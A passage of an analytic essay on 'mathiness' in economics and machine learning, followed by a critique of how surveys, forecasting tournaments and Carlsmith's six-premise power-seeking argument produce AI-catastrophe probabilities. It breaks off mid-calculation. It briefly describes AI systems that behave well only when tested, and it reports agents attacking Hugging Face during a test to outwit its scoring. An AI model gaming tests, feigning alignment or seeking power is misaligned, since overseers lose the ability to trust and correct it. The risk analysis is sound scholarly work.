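Lucas and Moll in effect let time run to infinity first and then made new knowledge rare. But a statistician has to measure growth in some particular year, and in any such year, if new knowledge is rare enough, the economy looks nothing like the original one.

The mismatch between the words and the symbols lies in the phrase "growth rate". Romer quotes Lucas and Moll's statement that $\beta$ "does not affect the growth rate, g". This is true of their $g$, the rate an economy approaches as time goes to infinity, but false of the rate a statistics office would report. Lucas and Moll are more careful in their introduction, where they claim equivalence only for "asymptotic behavior", meaning behaviour in that limit. This narrower claim is defensible, but "observationally"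 is the wrong word for it because nobody can observe an economy at infinity.

The blog Information Transfer Economics called Romer's criticism of Lucas and Moll "the true mathiness". It argued that letting $\beta$ go to zero first describes an economy in which new knowledge never arrives, and that no real economy is like this. On its account, the only sensible comparison is at dates much later than the typical wait for new knowledge, and at those dates Lucas and Moll are right.

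The blog has a point about real economies, since we learn little about ours by comparing it with a world that has no innovation. But Lucas and Moll wrote "arbitrarily low frequency", and a reader who takes this literally can choose a wait longer than recorded history. All three parties could accept that the two versions look alike after a long enough time, and that this takes longer as new knowledge becomes rarer. That statement would do less to make the original assumption acceptable, because it implies that new knowledge can't be too rare.

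### What happened when motives entered the argument

Romer also accused Lucas of error in a 2009 paper, where Lucas wrote that adding knowledge embodied in books, blueprints or machines to a growth model "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". Romer pointed out that in some well-known models it does. The economist David Andolfatto (2015) replied on his blog that Romer was quarrelling about English, not mathematics. He asked whether "does not necessarily" would have been better, and suggested that this change would end the dispute.

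By this point Romer and Andolfatto agreed about the mathematics, as Andolfatto's "not necessarily" was what Romer thought Lucas should have written, but the dispute had turned to motives and character. In *Why the Mathiness in Lucas (2009) Matters*, Romer said that Lucas had made the false statement "to hide a problem with the math of his own model". Andolfatto had already suggested that Romer might just be frustrated that his ideas hadn't displaced rival ones.

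An accusation of mathiness can easily be redirected, as the paper by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman that Romer discussed shows. They used a formula in which a country's wealth, measured in years of national income, settles at the saving rate divided by the growth rate, so halving growth doubles the ratio. If people save 10% of income, wealth settles at about 3.3 years of income when growth is 3% and 6.7 years when growth is 1.5%.

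Piketty and Zucman measured both saving and income net of depreciation, the wearing out of buildings and machines. Romer had learned from Per Krusell and Anthony Smith that holding net saving constant implicitly assumes people save a larger share of total income when growth slows. With capital wearing out at 3% a year, keeping net saving at 10% while growth halves requires total saving, including replacement of worn-out capital, to rise from 18% to 25% of total income. If total saving stayed at 18%, the ratio of wealth to total income would rise by only a third. The dramatic result therefore depends on that assumption about saving. Romer was nonetheless mild about Piketty and Zucman, praising the "admirable clarity and precision" of their empirical work and saying only that they too may have given theory less detail because readers no longer expected it.

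DeLong said this treated them as "a canonical example" of mathiness, which overstates what the paper says. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, he rejected the verdict and accused Krusell and Smith of mathiness instead. They had assumed that capital depreciates at 10% a year, whereas Piketty's historical estimates were between 1% and 2%. DeLong calculated that in a country like France before the First World War, with capital worth seven years of income, depreciation at that rate would use up 70% of gross output.

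DeLong's own figure appears to confuse net with gross income. Piketty's ratios compare wealth with net income. At 10% depreciation, capital worth seven years of net income loses 0.7 years of net income annually. Gross income is then 1.7 times net income, so depreciation takes about 41% of it. That is still far too high if Piketty's estimates are roughly right, so DeLong's objection still holds. By Romer's definition, a slip like this is an error, not mathiness, but a hostile reader could easily use it to accuse DeLong of mathiness too.

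Romer did have some evidence that more than carelessness was involved. He and others had told Lucas and Moll about the problem with the limits before publication, and Lucas and Moll left the claim in. But they may have thought the objection unimportant, and Information Transfer Economics also treats it that way. They were open about other weaknesses, such as being unable to prove that the steady growth path they computed exists or is unique. Romer also had a stake in the outcome. His own growth models use monopolistic competition, in which firms have some power over prices, while the people he accused preferred models in which firms take prices as given.

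Even sympathetic readers disagreed about the alleged motive for mathiness. DeLong took mathiness to mean "restricting your microfoundations in advance to guarantee a particular political result". Romer said the politics was purely academic, a matter of group loyalty with no effect on national policy. Gans found this part of the argument "murkier" than the complaint about sloppy theory and suspected that competition for space in top journals explained more.

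A reader with some mathematics can check whether Lucas and Moll's double limit exists, but can't tell from the paper why they wrote "observationally equivalent". Adding a claim about motive also gives defenders something easier to answer than the mathematics. Romer didn't need such a claim either, since he acknowledged in *Mathiness and Academic Identity* that authors can use this style to persuade themselves as well as their readers. If so, a sincere author can write mathiness, and showing that the author was sincere doesn't repair the argument.

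### Chameleon models

In *Chameleons* (2020), the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer describes a related problem that can arise even when a model's original author has done nothing wrong. He calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have only dubious connections to the real world but people apply its conclusions to the real economy without enough scrutiny.

Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, reproduces his account of how this happens. An economist, Q, works out that conclusion X follows from certain assumptions. Others write that "Q shows that X", which is harmless as shorthand, but some readers start to treat X as a plausible statement about the world. When a sceptic attacks the assumptions, defenders reply that every model has unrealistic assumptions, or that X is an empirical matter and deserves to be taken seriously until tests reject it. Either reply shields X from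 scrutiny, so people can keep using it in policy arguments.

Pfleiderer wants economists to filter out models with implausible assumptions before applying them. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should instead test such models rigorously against data wherever possible. Testing is the better policy when data are plentiful, because models with strange assumptions sometimes predict well and a filter would discard them. Testing helps much less with a model of something that has never happened. Such a model may go untested for decades, and the lack of a refutation is then a very weak reason to trust it.

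### Mathiness in machine learning

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt (2018) applied Romer's term "mathiness" to machine learning, the field that produces modern AI. They define it as a tangling of formal and informal claims, so that vague definitions hide problems in the theory and apparent technical depth makes weak arguments in the prose seem stronger. Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague expected them to impress reviewers but not to improve the work.

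One of their examples is the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. The paper includes a theorem that the method converges on convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Training a neural network is more like crossing terrain with many hills and valleys, so the theorem gives little evidence about how Adam performs in the paper's main use for it. Other researchers later found that the proof was also wrong. Yet Adam performed well in experiments and became one of the standard ways to train neural networks. The theorem's flaws were a reason to ignore it, but anyone who concluded from them that Adam didn't work would have missed a useful method.

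Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise an equation in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. The equation gives the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the "optimization power" applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Lipton and Steinhardt object that this treats intelligence and optimisation power as quantities that a single number can measure. The equation can still help people distinguish the effort put into improving a system from the difficulty of improving it. But since nobody has units for either quantity, it can't support a claim about how fast an intelligence explosion would happen.

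Lipton and Steinhardt handled motive much better than Romer did. They used their own papers as examples, including a discussion by Steinhardt of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had limited relevance to the algorithm he was proposing. Most of their other examples came from established researchers they admired. They also said that a paper with one of these faults isn't necessarily bad and that the fault isn't grounds for condemning the paper's authors.

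Later papers suggest that the incentives haven't changed much. *Position* (2026) examines claims to be "state of the art" and finds that most comparisons between leading models lack the statistical support the phrase implies. It recommends plainer wording such as "ranks first on this benchmark". *Position* (2025) argues that machine-learning conferences need an official place to publish refutations, because critics often dispute flawed papers in blog posts, social media threads and preprints, which carry less authority. The mathiness dispute also took place largely on blogs.

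### Four questions that leave motive out

Readers can look for the same faults without deciding whether anyone meant to mislead them:

1. Does each symbol have a stated real-world meaning?
2. Does the published result come from the published calculation?
3. Would the data have allowed a different form with a different answer?
4. Does the claim weaken when someone challenges it and return to full strength afterwards?

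A model can pass all four questions and still be wrong about the world. A bad answer means the mathematics doesn't support a particular claim, but the rest of the work may be fine, as it was with Adam. It makes sense to start with the claim that matters most. The economist Chris House, quoted in Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, points out that loose mathematics does little harm when it is peripheral to a paper.

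Lucas and Moll give their symbols fairly clear meanings. They define productivity as output per unit of working time, and they take $\theta$ from American earnings data. But they admit that the growth studies they draw on provide no evidence about another parameter, which measures how much extra search time helps. An earlier economist had set it to 0.5, partly because that value made the formula easy to work with. Lucas and Moll use 0.3. A symbol can have a clear meaning while its value is close to a guess, so a reader should ask about both.

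Software can't answer the question about meaning. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes translating five statistical arguments into a language that lets a computer check every step. People still had to judge whether each formal statement matched the paper's claim.

To see whether a result comes from the calculation, a reader has to separate the model's inputs from its outputs. The economy in Lucas and Moll's model grows at 2% a year, like the United States, because they chose a constant to make it do so. They say this plainly, but anyone who cited the 2% as evidence for the model would be citing an input. "Observationally equivalent" was supposed to be an output, but the calculation doesn't establish it.

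The form of an equation can matter more than any number in it. Suppose some quantity measures 10, 12 and 14.4 in three successive years, with an error of about 5% either way. An exponential curve with growth of 20% a year fits these figures exactly. A straight line that rises by 2.2 a year passes through 10, 12.2 and 14.4, which is also within the error. The quantity reaches 100 after about 13 years on the curve and about 41 years on the line. A modeller who publishes only the curve has made a choice that brings the date about 28 years closer, even if every calculation is correct. Such choices are especially important in models that output dates, like the one behind *AI 2027*.

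To their credit, Lucas and Moll publish several versions of their model and say that some of their results change a great deal between them. In the main version, the least productive people spend all their time looking for others to learn from. If people can learn only from those slightly ahead of them, people in the middle of the productivity range search hardest.

Readers can check whether a claim weakens and then recovers by comparing what its supporters say in places such as the abstract, the technical sections, the reply to critics and the next article for a general audience. Lucas and Moll limit the equivalence to the very long run in their introduction but drop the limit eight pages later, where the reader needs persuading. A claim that weakens and stays weaker does not fit this pattern. According to DeLong, Krusell and Smith halved their depreciation rate when they revised their paper,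 and changed their statement that slower growth would raise the wealth ratio "only very marginally" to "only modestly". DeLong thought they should have gone further, but they had at least moved towards the evidence.

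## How a judgment becomes a probability of catastrophe

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from one of three procedures. Researchers survey many people and report the median, forecasters debate each other before answering, or one person breaks the catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. The procedures differ a lot in how much reasoning they record. In all three, the uncertain part is a number based on someone's judgment, and no later calculation can turn it into a measurement of the risk.

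### Asking thousands of researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in late 2024. The 2024 answers were published more than 18 months later.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 edition, gives the best account of what goes into these surveys. The researchers emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, reaching 18,459 working addresses. They offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that the money raised the response rate. They described the subject vaguely in the invitations so that people with strong views about it would not be more likely than others to reply. About 15% took part, and each answered one of three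 randomly assigned questions about extinction with a percentage.

| Event in the question | 2022 median and mean | 2023 median and mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | – | 5%, 14.4% |

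AI Impacts treats the similarity of these medians as a sign that the result is robust. Respondents also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI, and their median probability for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%.

Losing control of AI is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the event in the second row can't be more likely than the event in the first. Yet its median and mean estimates were higher in both years. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. But the gap between the 2023 means is 3.2 points, about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the phrase about losing control brought a particular disaster to mind, and people judge a disaster more likely when they can picture it.

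That effect of wording is as large as the most quoted change in the new survey. The median answer to the first question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, the same difference as between the first two rows of the table. Portfolio reports that the mean rose much less, to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its answers. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51% across all three wordings. Saying that the median doubled therefore makes the change of opinion sound bigger than it probably was.

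Other changes to a question matter far more. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and the answer was 17 years away. It was 34 years away when they named the years and asked for the probabilities instead. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. They also cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower answers, and the gap between question formats was nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Grace and colleagues think expertise might protect AI researchers from an effect like that. They note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so seeing more examples of risks might not lower their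 answers drastically. This argument is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, and a direct test on researchers would be inexpensive.

Who answers may matter even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes the mix of groups less likely to be skewed, but within each group, worried researchers could still have been more or less likely to reply than unworried ones. Portfolio adds that the latest survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find researchers to survey.

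People who chose to attend a public event gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the first question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the researchers' 2023 median. The two medians are only roughly comparable, because the audience picked from ranges instead of typing a number and the question had an added remark about AI advancing "unimpeded". Interviews with insiders are also subject to self-selection. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers an interview series in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he considers absurdly high. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that filmed the series, acknowledges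 that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part.

Familiarity with the subject also varies among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) starts from the gap between the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Its survey found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. People worried about AI can infer that the low estimates come from people who haven't heard the arguments. Sceptics can reply that those who find the arguments convincing are the ones who go on to study them. Both effects could be present, and a single survey can't separate them.

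So the surveys show that worry about extreme outcomes is widespread among people who publish AI research, but they can't settle whether 5% or 10% is closer to the truth. Asking the same people again doesn't solve this. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* took part in a Delphi study, a method in which people answer, see how the group answered, and answer again. This can remove misunderstandings and careless answers, but the group has no outside result to check its final answers against.

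### Making forecasters argue first

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts, superforecasters and others spent months forecasting threats to humanity. Participants wrote down their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, and those who succeeded earned money. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the best exercise of its kind, though they think the resulting numbers should not guide policy.

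The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but the top of the experts' middle half is 48 times the bottom. Headlines that contrast the two groups leave out this larger disagreement among the experts.

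Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. If the two sides had disagreed mainly because each lacked facts the other knew, months of paid argument should have brought them closer. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broad differences in worldview that go beyond AI. They also read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. One suggestion was that an AI would cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity. This suggests that the forecasters had little evidence to work with despite the careful procedure, though it doesn't show that all of them reasoned badly.

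The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, and nobody could be paid after an extinction, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This method is called reciprocal scoring. When researchers tried it on forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, it did as well as the usual scoring against outcomes. Its designers assume that people get closer to the truth when they try harder, and that participants have no easier way to predict each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption for AI extinction because there is so little evidence to study. The second is weaker now that the institute has published the medians, because someone entering a new tournament could start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust slightly. If later forecasts are closer together, this may be the reason.

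The institute's newer panel avoids some of these difficulties by asking conditional questions, which produced the medians quoted in the first section: 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Conditional answers are easier to interpret than a single total because they separate beliefs about how fast AI will progress from beliefs about how dangerous it is. Calculating a total also requires a probability for each speed, and the 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 that the institute initially reported is unsuitable. Its experts had been asked what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute restored the original wording after criticism. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance.

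Superforecasters may give low extinction figures even if they expect fast progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years sooner than the experts expected. They may not be the same people who took part in 2022, and everyone has seen a lot of progress since then. Still, the result suggests that much of the disagreement over extinction is about what happens after AI becomes very capable.

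### Multiplying six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to make that later part explicit while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand well enough what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. Carlsmith argues that such systems may seek power as a means to whatever else they are pursuing, and that humans could permanently lose control of the future to them by 2070.

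He divides this argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last two columns below show how the overall probability changes when each of the first five figures is lowered or raised by ten points.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 55% | 75% |
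| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 5. This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
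| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

In symbols, with $A_1$ to $A_6$ for the premises, the calculation is

$$P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_6) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_6 \mid A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_5)$$

The formula is an undisputed theorem of probability, but few people could say why premise 3 deserves 40% and not 50%. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points more than doubles the answer, and lowering each by ten cuts it by about two thirds. Carlsmith's own tests with low and high values gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever considerations come to mind, so anyone who quotes the report's "5%" without that remark is claiming more than he did.

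The figures also differ in how much thought went into them. Carlsmith discusses incentives, alignment and correction at length, but he does not argue for the 65% for premise 1 in the report. He takes it from his own forecast of AI progress, informed by other investigations at Open Philanthropy. Of the 95% for premise 6 he writes, "I haven't thought about this one very much". Raising it to 100% would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the total. The two figures of 40% matter much more. A ten-point cut to either would remove a quarter of the total risk, while the same cut to the 80% would remove an eighth.

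Splitting an argument into steps can introduce bias. People are often reluctant to write down very high probabilities, so adding steps tends to push the product down. If someone has good reason to be 98% sure of each of ten steps but cautiously writes 90% for each, the product is 35% instead of 82%. People may also forget to take the earlier premises as given when they estimate a later one. Someone who really imagines a world where AI systems have caused a trillion dollars in damage, after earlier warnings were ignored, should probably be more worried about premise 5 than they are today. Carlsmith discusses both problems and, as a check, reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits that this isn't much of a test, because he was already used to thinking about the original six.

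His total is also a lower bound for the risk he describes, since AI systems could take over in ways that don't fit all six premises. He would add a percentage point or two to account for those cases.

The decomposition is useful mainly because it shows people where they disagree. Suppose one reader keeps all of Carlsmith's figures except premise 3, which she lowers from 40% to 10% because she expects alignment to be fairly easy. Another changes only premise 5, also from 40% to 10%, because he expects governments to shut down dangerous systems in time. Both arrive at 1.3%, so if they compared only their totals, they would think they agreed. By comparing premises, they can see that research on alignment should change her mind, while the history of how governments respond to disasters should change his.

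Splitting the argument into premises also makes it harder to hold an extreme total without noticing what it requires. A total of one in a million requires the six premises to average 10% (the geometric average, since the figures multiply). Someone who accepts Carlsmith's figures for premises 1, 2 and 6 would have to give the other three about 1.3% each on average, which is a confident view about alignment and human institutions. Yampolskiy's 99% would require an average of 99.8% per premise if it rested on this argument alone. He could reply that there are many other routes to disaster, but he would then need to explain what they are.

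But the decomposition contains no evidence for its premises, so that has to come from elsewhere. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) looks for evidence on claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises. One is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can investigate in existing systems. Evidence of this ability could support premise 3, because a system that can tell when people are testing it could behave well only then.

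The decomposition shows which probability a new piece of evidence bears on, but not how much that probability should change. Smartmania reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, mostly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it. Someone might then raise their probability for premise 4, because the agents went well beyond what their developers intended. Someone else might lower theirs for premise 5, because the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars and investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

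In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. He could have become more confident that powerful systems were coming, although certainty about premises 1 and 2 would raise the product only to 9.9%, before the extra point or two for other routes. Or he could have become less confident that people can keep control, and raised both figures of 40% to about 57%, which gives 10.4%. Readers can't tell which of these happened, although the main reason for using six premises was to make such differences visible.

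### The same judgments with a different average

Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about every step affects the result of a similar multi-step argument. He collected estimates for each step from people who follow the debate, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation to generate a large set of synthetic forecasts, each made by drawing one estimate per step and multiplying them. His headline figure for the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was 1.6%. About a third of the synthetic forecasts were below 1%, while 7.6% were above 35%.

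That number depends heavily on how Bates averaged the forecasts. He used the geometric mean of the odds, which means he converted each probability into odds, multiplied the odds together, took the nth root (where n is the number of forecasts) and converted the result back into a probability. The ordinary average of the same forecasts is 9.65%, about six times as high.

Averaging forecasts directly can give a very different result from taking the geometric mean of their odds. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. As odds, they are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean of those corresponds to a probability of about 9.1%. The right method depends on what the forecasts represent. If two people with the same information disagree about the same world, there are decent arguments for the geometric mean. But if one person thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or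 50%, they should act on 25.5%, because in a thousand such situations they should expect 5 catastrophes from the 500 where the risk is 1% and 250 from the 500 where it is 50%.

Bates's data come from people who disagree, but he interprets the spread of their estimates as a range of worlds we might be living in. On that interpretation the ordinary average is the better one, as critics told him, and the headline figure should have been closer to 10%. Random sampling cannot have lowered the figure, because when the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages.

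He made a fair defence, saying that he preferred the geometric mean only weakly and that his main point was that any single number hides the distribution. If alignment is going to be either easy or nearly impossible, the most valuable work might be finding out which. But anyone can split a 10% risk into even chances of 19% and 1%, and the split helps with such choices only if they can identify a real difference between the two worlds. Disagreement among survey respondents doesn't establish such a difference, since some of them may simply be wrong.

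### Three ways to justify a number, and whether all of them fail

All three procedures start from a person's judgment, so it matters what could justify that judgment to someone who doesn't share it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that there are only three ways to justify it. A forecaster can reason inductively from similar past cases, reason deductively from a reliable theory, or ask others to accept a considered but subjective guess. They think none of these can currently support a probability of extinction from AI.

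Inductive estimates need a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the new one. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these cases are no evidence of whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Even a mechanical rule doesn't help much if someone first has to choose the cases. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, estimates the chance of an event that has never happened in $n$ trials as $1/(n+2)$. If the trials are past technologies that transformed society, none of which wiped out humanity, the estimate depends on which technologies qualify. Counting 20 of them gives 4.5%, while counting 200 gives 0.5%.

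They concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, since every new case differs somewhat from the old ones. This weakens the argument slightly, because an imperfect reference class can still give a reason to raise or lower a probability, even if it can't determine one. For instance, a long record of humans containing dangerous technologies is some reason to lower the probability of premise 5.

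Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of a risk that can be estimated by deduction is an asteroid impact. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to rarer large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to cause a global collapse. AI has no comparable theory. Forecasters have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but the assumptions are much shakier, and the comparison doesn't address loss of control. Carlsmith's multiplication doesn't fill this gap, because he deduces his 5% from six probabilities that are not themselves deduced.

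That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The blogger Scott Alexander has defended probabilities for one-off events, and they largely agree with him that such probabilities are acceptable in principle. Every presidential election happens only once, yet "70% likely" is more informative than "likely". They object on empirical grounds that forecasts of AI extinction in particular are unreliable and lack justification, which they say could change with better evidence. They object only to using these forecasts in public policy, not in academic work or to help with private decisions. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine.

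With those limits, the argument is largely right about precise numbers. Nobody has shown a sceptic why 5% is better supported than 1% or 15%. But the judgments may still have some value, because the three kinds of reasoning can support one another. A doctor facing a very unusual case may have a few loosely similar patients, an incomplete theory of the disease and some experience. None of these alone would justify an estimate of 30%, but together they may rule out both 0.1% and 95%. It is less clear whether estimates of AI extinction have even that much support, and the spread among experts in the 2022 tournament suggests they may not. The argument doesn't settle this, because it only shows that each method fails to give a number by itself.

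Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published figures are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment in the AI safety community. Both effects are plausible, but the essay includes no measurements of either. In a footnote, they acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because the people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a sensible rule for deciding whether to pass a law, but finding out whether 3% is too high or too low requires looking for errors in both directions.

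They don't entirely avoid such judgments themselves. They write that policies restricting AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", which is a claim about how a probability would change when they say nobody can estimate it. A reader objected that the same uncertainty applies to this claim. The two positions are consistent, because it is often easier to tell whether an action raises a risk than how large the risk is, as with driving faster on an icy road. But the claim needs its own evidence, and they left their argument for it to a later essay.

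Another reader pointed out that AI risk has no obvious baseline in which nobody does anything about the danger, a problem that also applies to Carlsmith's figure. A probability of an asteroid impact can leave out human action, and people can then ask how much a deflection mission would reduce it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies work on keeping it controllable as part of making a product that sells. Carlsmith's 5% already allows for warning shots, regulation and attempts at correction. A politician who took it as the risk if governments did nothing, and concluded that it was low enough to do nothing, would underestimate the risk of inaction because the figure already assumes some regulation.

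Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have kept to their conclusion since 2024, as the version of their essay cited in the first section has "(still)" before "too unreliable" in its title. They accept that people can reasonably trust a geopolitical forecaster who gives no reasons but has often been right before. They doubt that any such record could justify trusting a probability of extinction.

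## Whether a forecaster's record can vouch for the number

Forecasters with a good record can earn authority while keeping the discretion that Porter's experts gave up, because people judge them by their results. This would be convenient in debates about AI risk, because if nobody can justify a particular number by argument, perhaps people should use the best forecaster's.

Superforecasters have the best claim to authority based on a forecasting record. The name originally referred to the top 2% of participants in forecasting tournaments, ranked by Brier score, as Murmann and Beisemann note. The AI researchers who answer surveys have no such record, and Grace and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. The superforecasters' record also has gaps. Good Judgment, which markets their forecasts, says it has no data on whether any individual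 superforecaster beat any individual intelligence analyst in an often-cited 2013–2014 study.

### How scoring rules work

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a grade. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, set out the two most common rules for yes-or-no events. Written as penalties, so that lower is better, they are

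$$\text{Brier} = (p-x)^2 \qquad\quad \text{log} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the event happens} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Serafini and colleagues' Brier score is twice as large, with the sign reversed, which makes no difference to who wins.)

Suppose a candidate really has an 80% chance of winning an election. The table shows the penalties for three possible forecasts.

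| Forecast | Brier: wins | Brier: loses | Brier: average | Log: wins | Log: loses | Log: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

In a single election the forecaster who says 100% may do best, but over many similar elections the one who says 80% gets the lowest average penalty under both rules. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability.

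The Brier score and the log score differ most for rare events. Serafini and colleagues consider an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, similar to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, just before one struck there. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says the event is impossible does better on average than one who says 3 in 1,000. Under the log score, the forecaster who says it is impossible gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

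In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this lopsided penalty gives uncertain forecasters a reason to report the high end of their range. I don't think this shows that the scores inflate forecasts of risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million. As the essay says in a footnote, her best answer under either rule is the average, 1%. But the average is also the figure she should act on, as in the earlier example of a risk equally likely to be 1% or 50%.

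### How many questions would expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to track records is that a forecaster could have an excellent one while greatly overestimating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event and report it, except that G never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that F outscores G. They therefore call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable".

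Those figures assume that F and G answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores is then luck, because one of them may get easier questions or more surprising outcomes. The essay also drops constants from its calculation. Restoring them raises the number of forecasts needed when forecasters answer different questions to about 2 billion with the log score and 2 trillion with the Brier score.

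But nothing stops an organiser from giving both forecasters the same questions, as tournaments normally do. F and G then get identical scores on every question with a true probability above 1%, and that source of luck disappears. The essay doesn't work out this case, but the calculation is short. Write $e$ for G's floor of 0.01. On a question with true probability $p$ below $e$, F's average advantage under the log score is approximately $p\ln(p/e) + e - p$. Averaging over all questions, including those where the advantage is zero, gives

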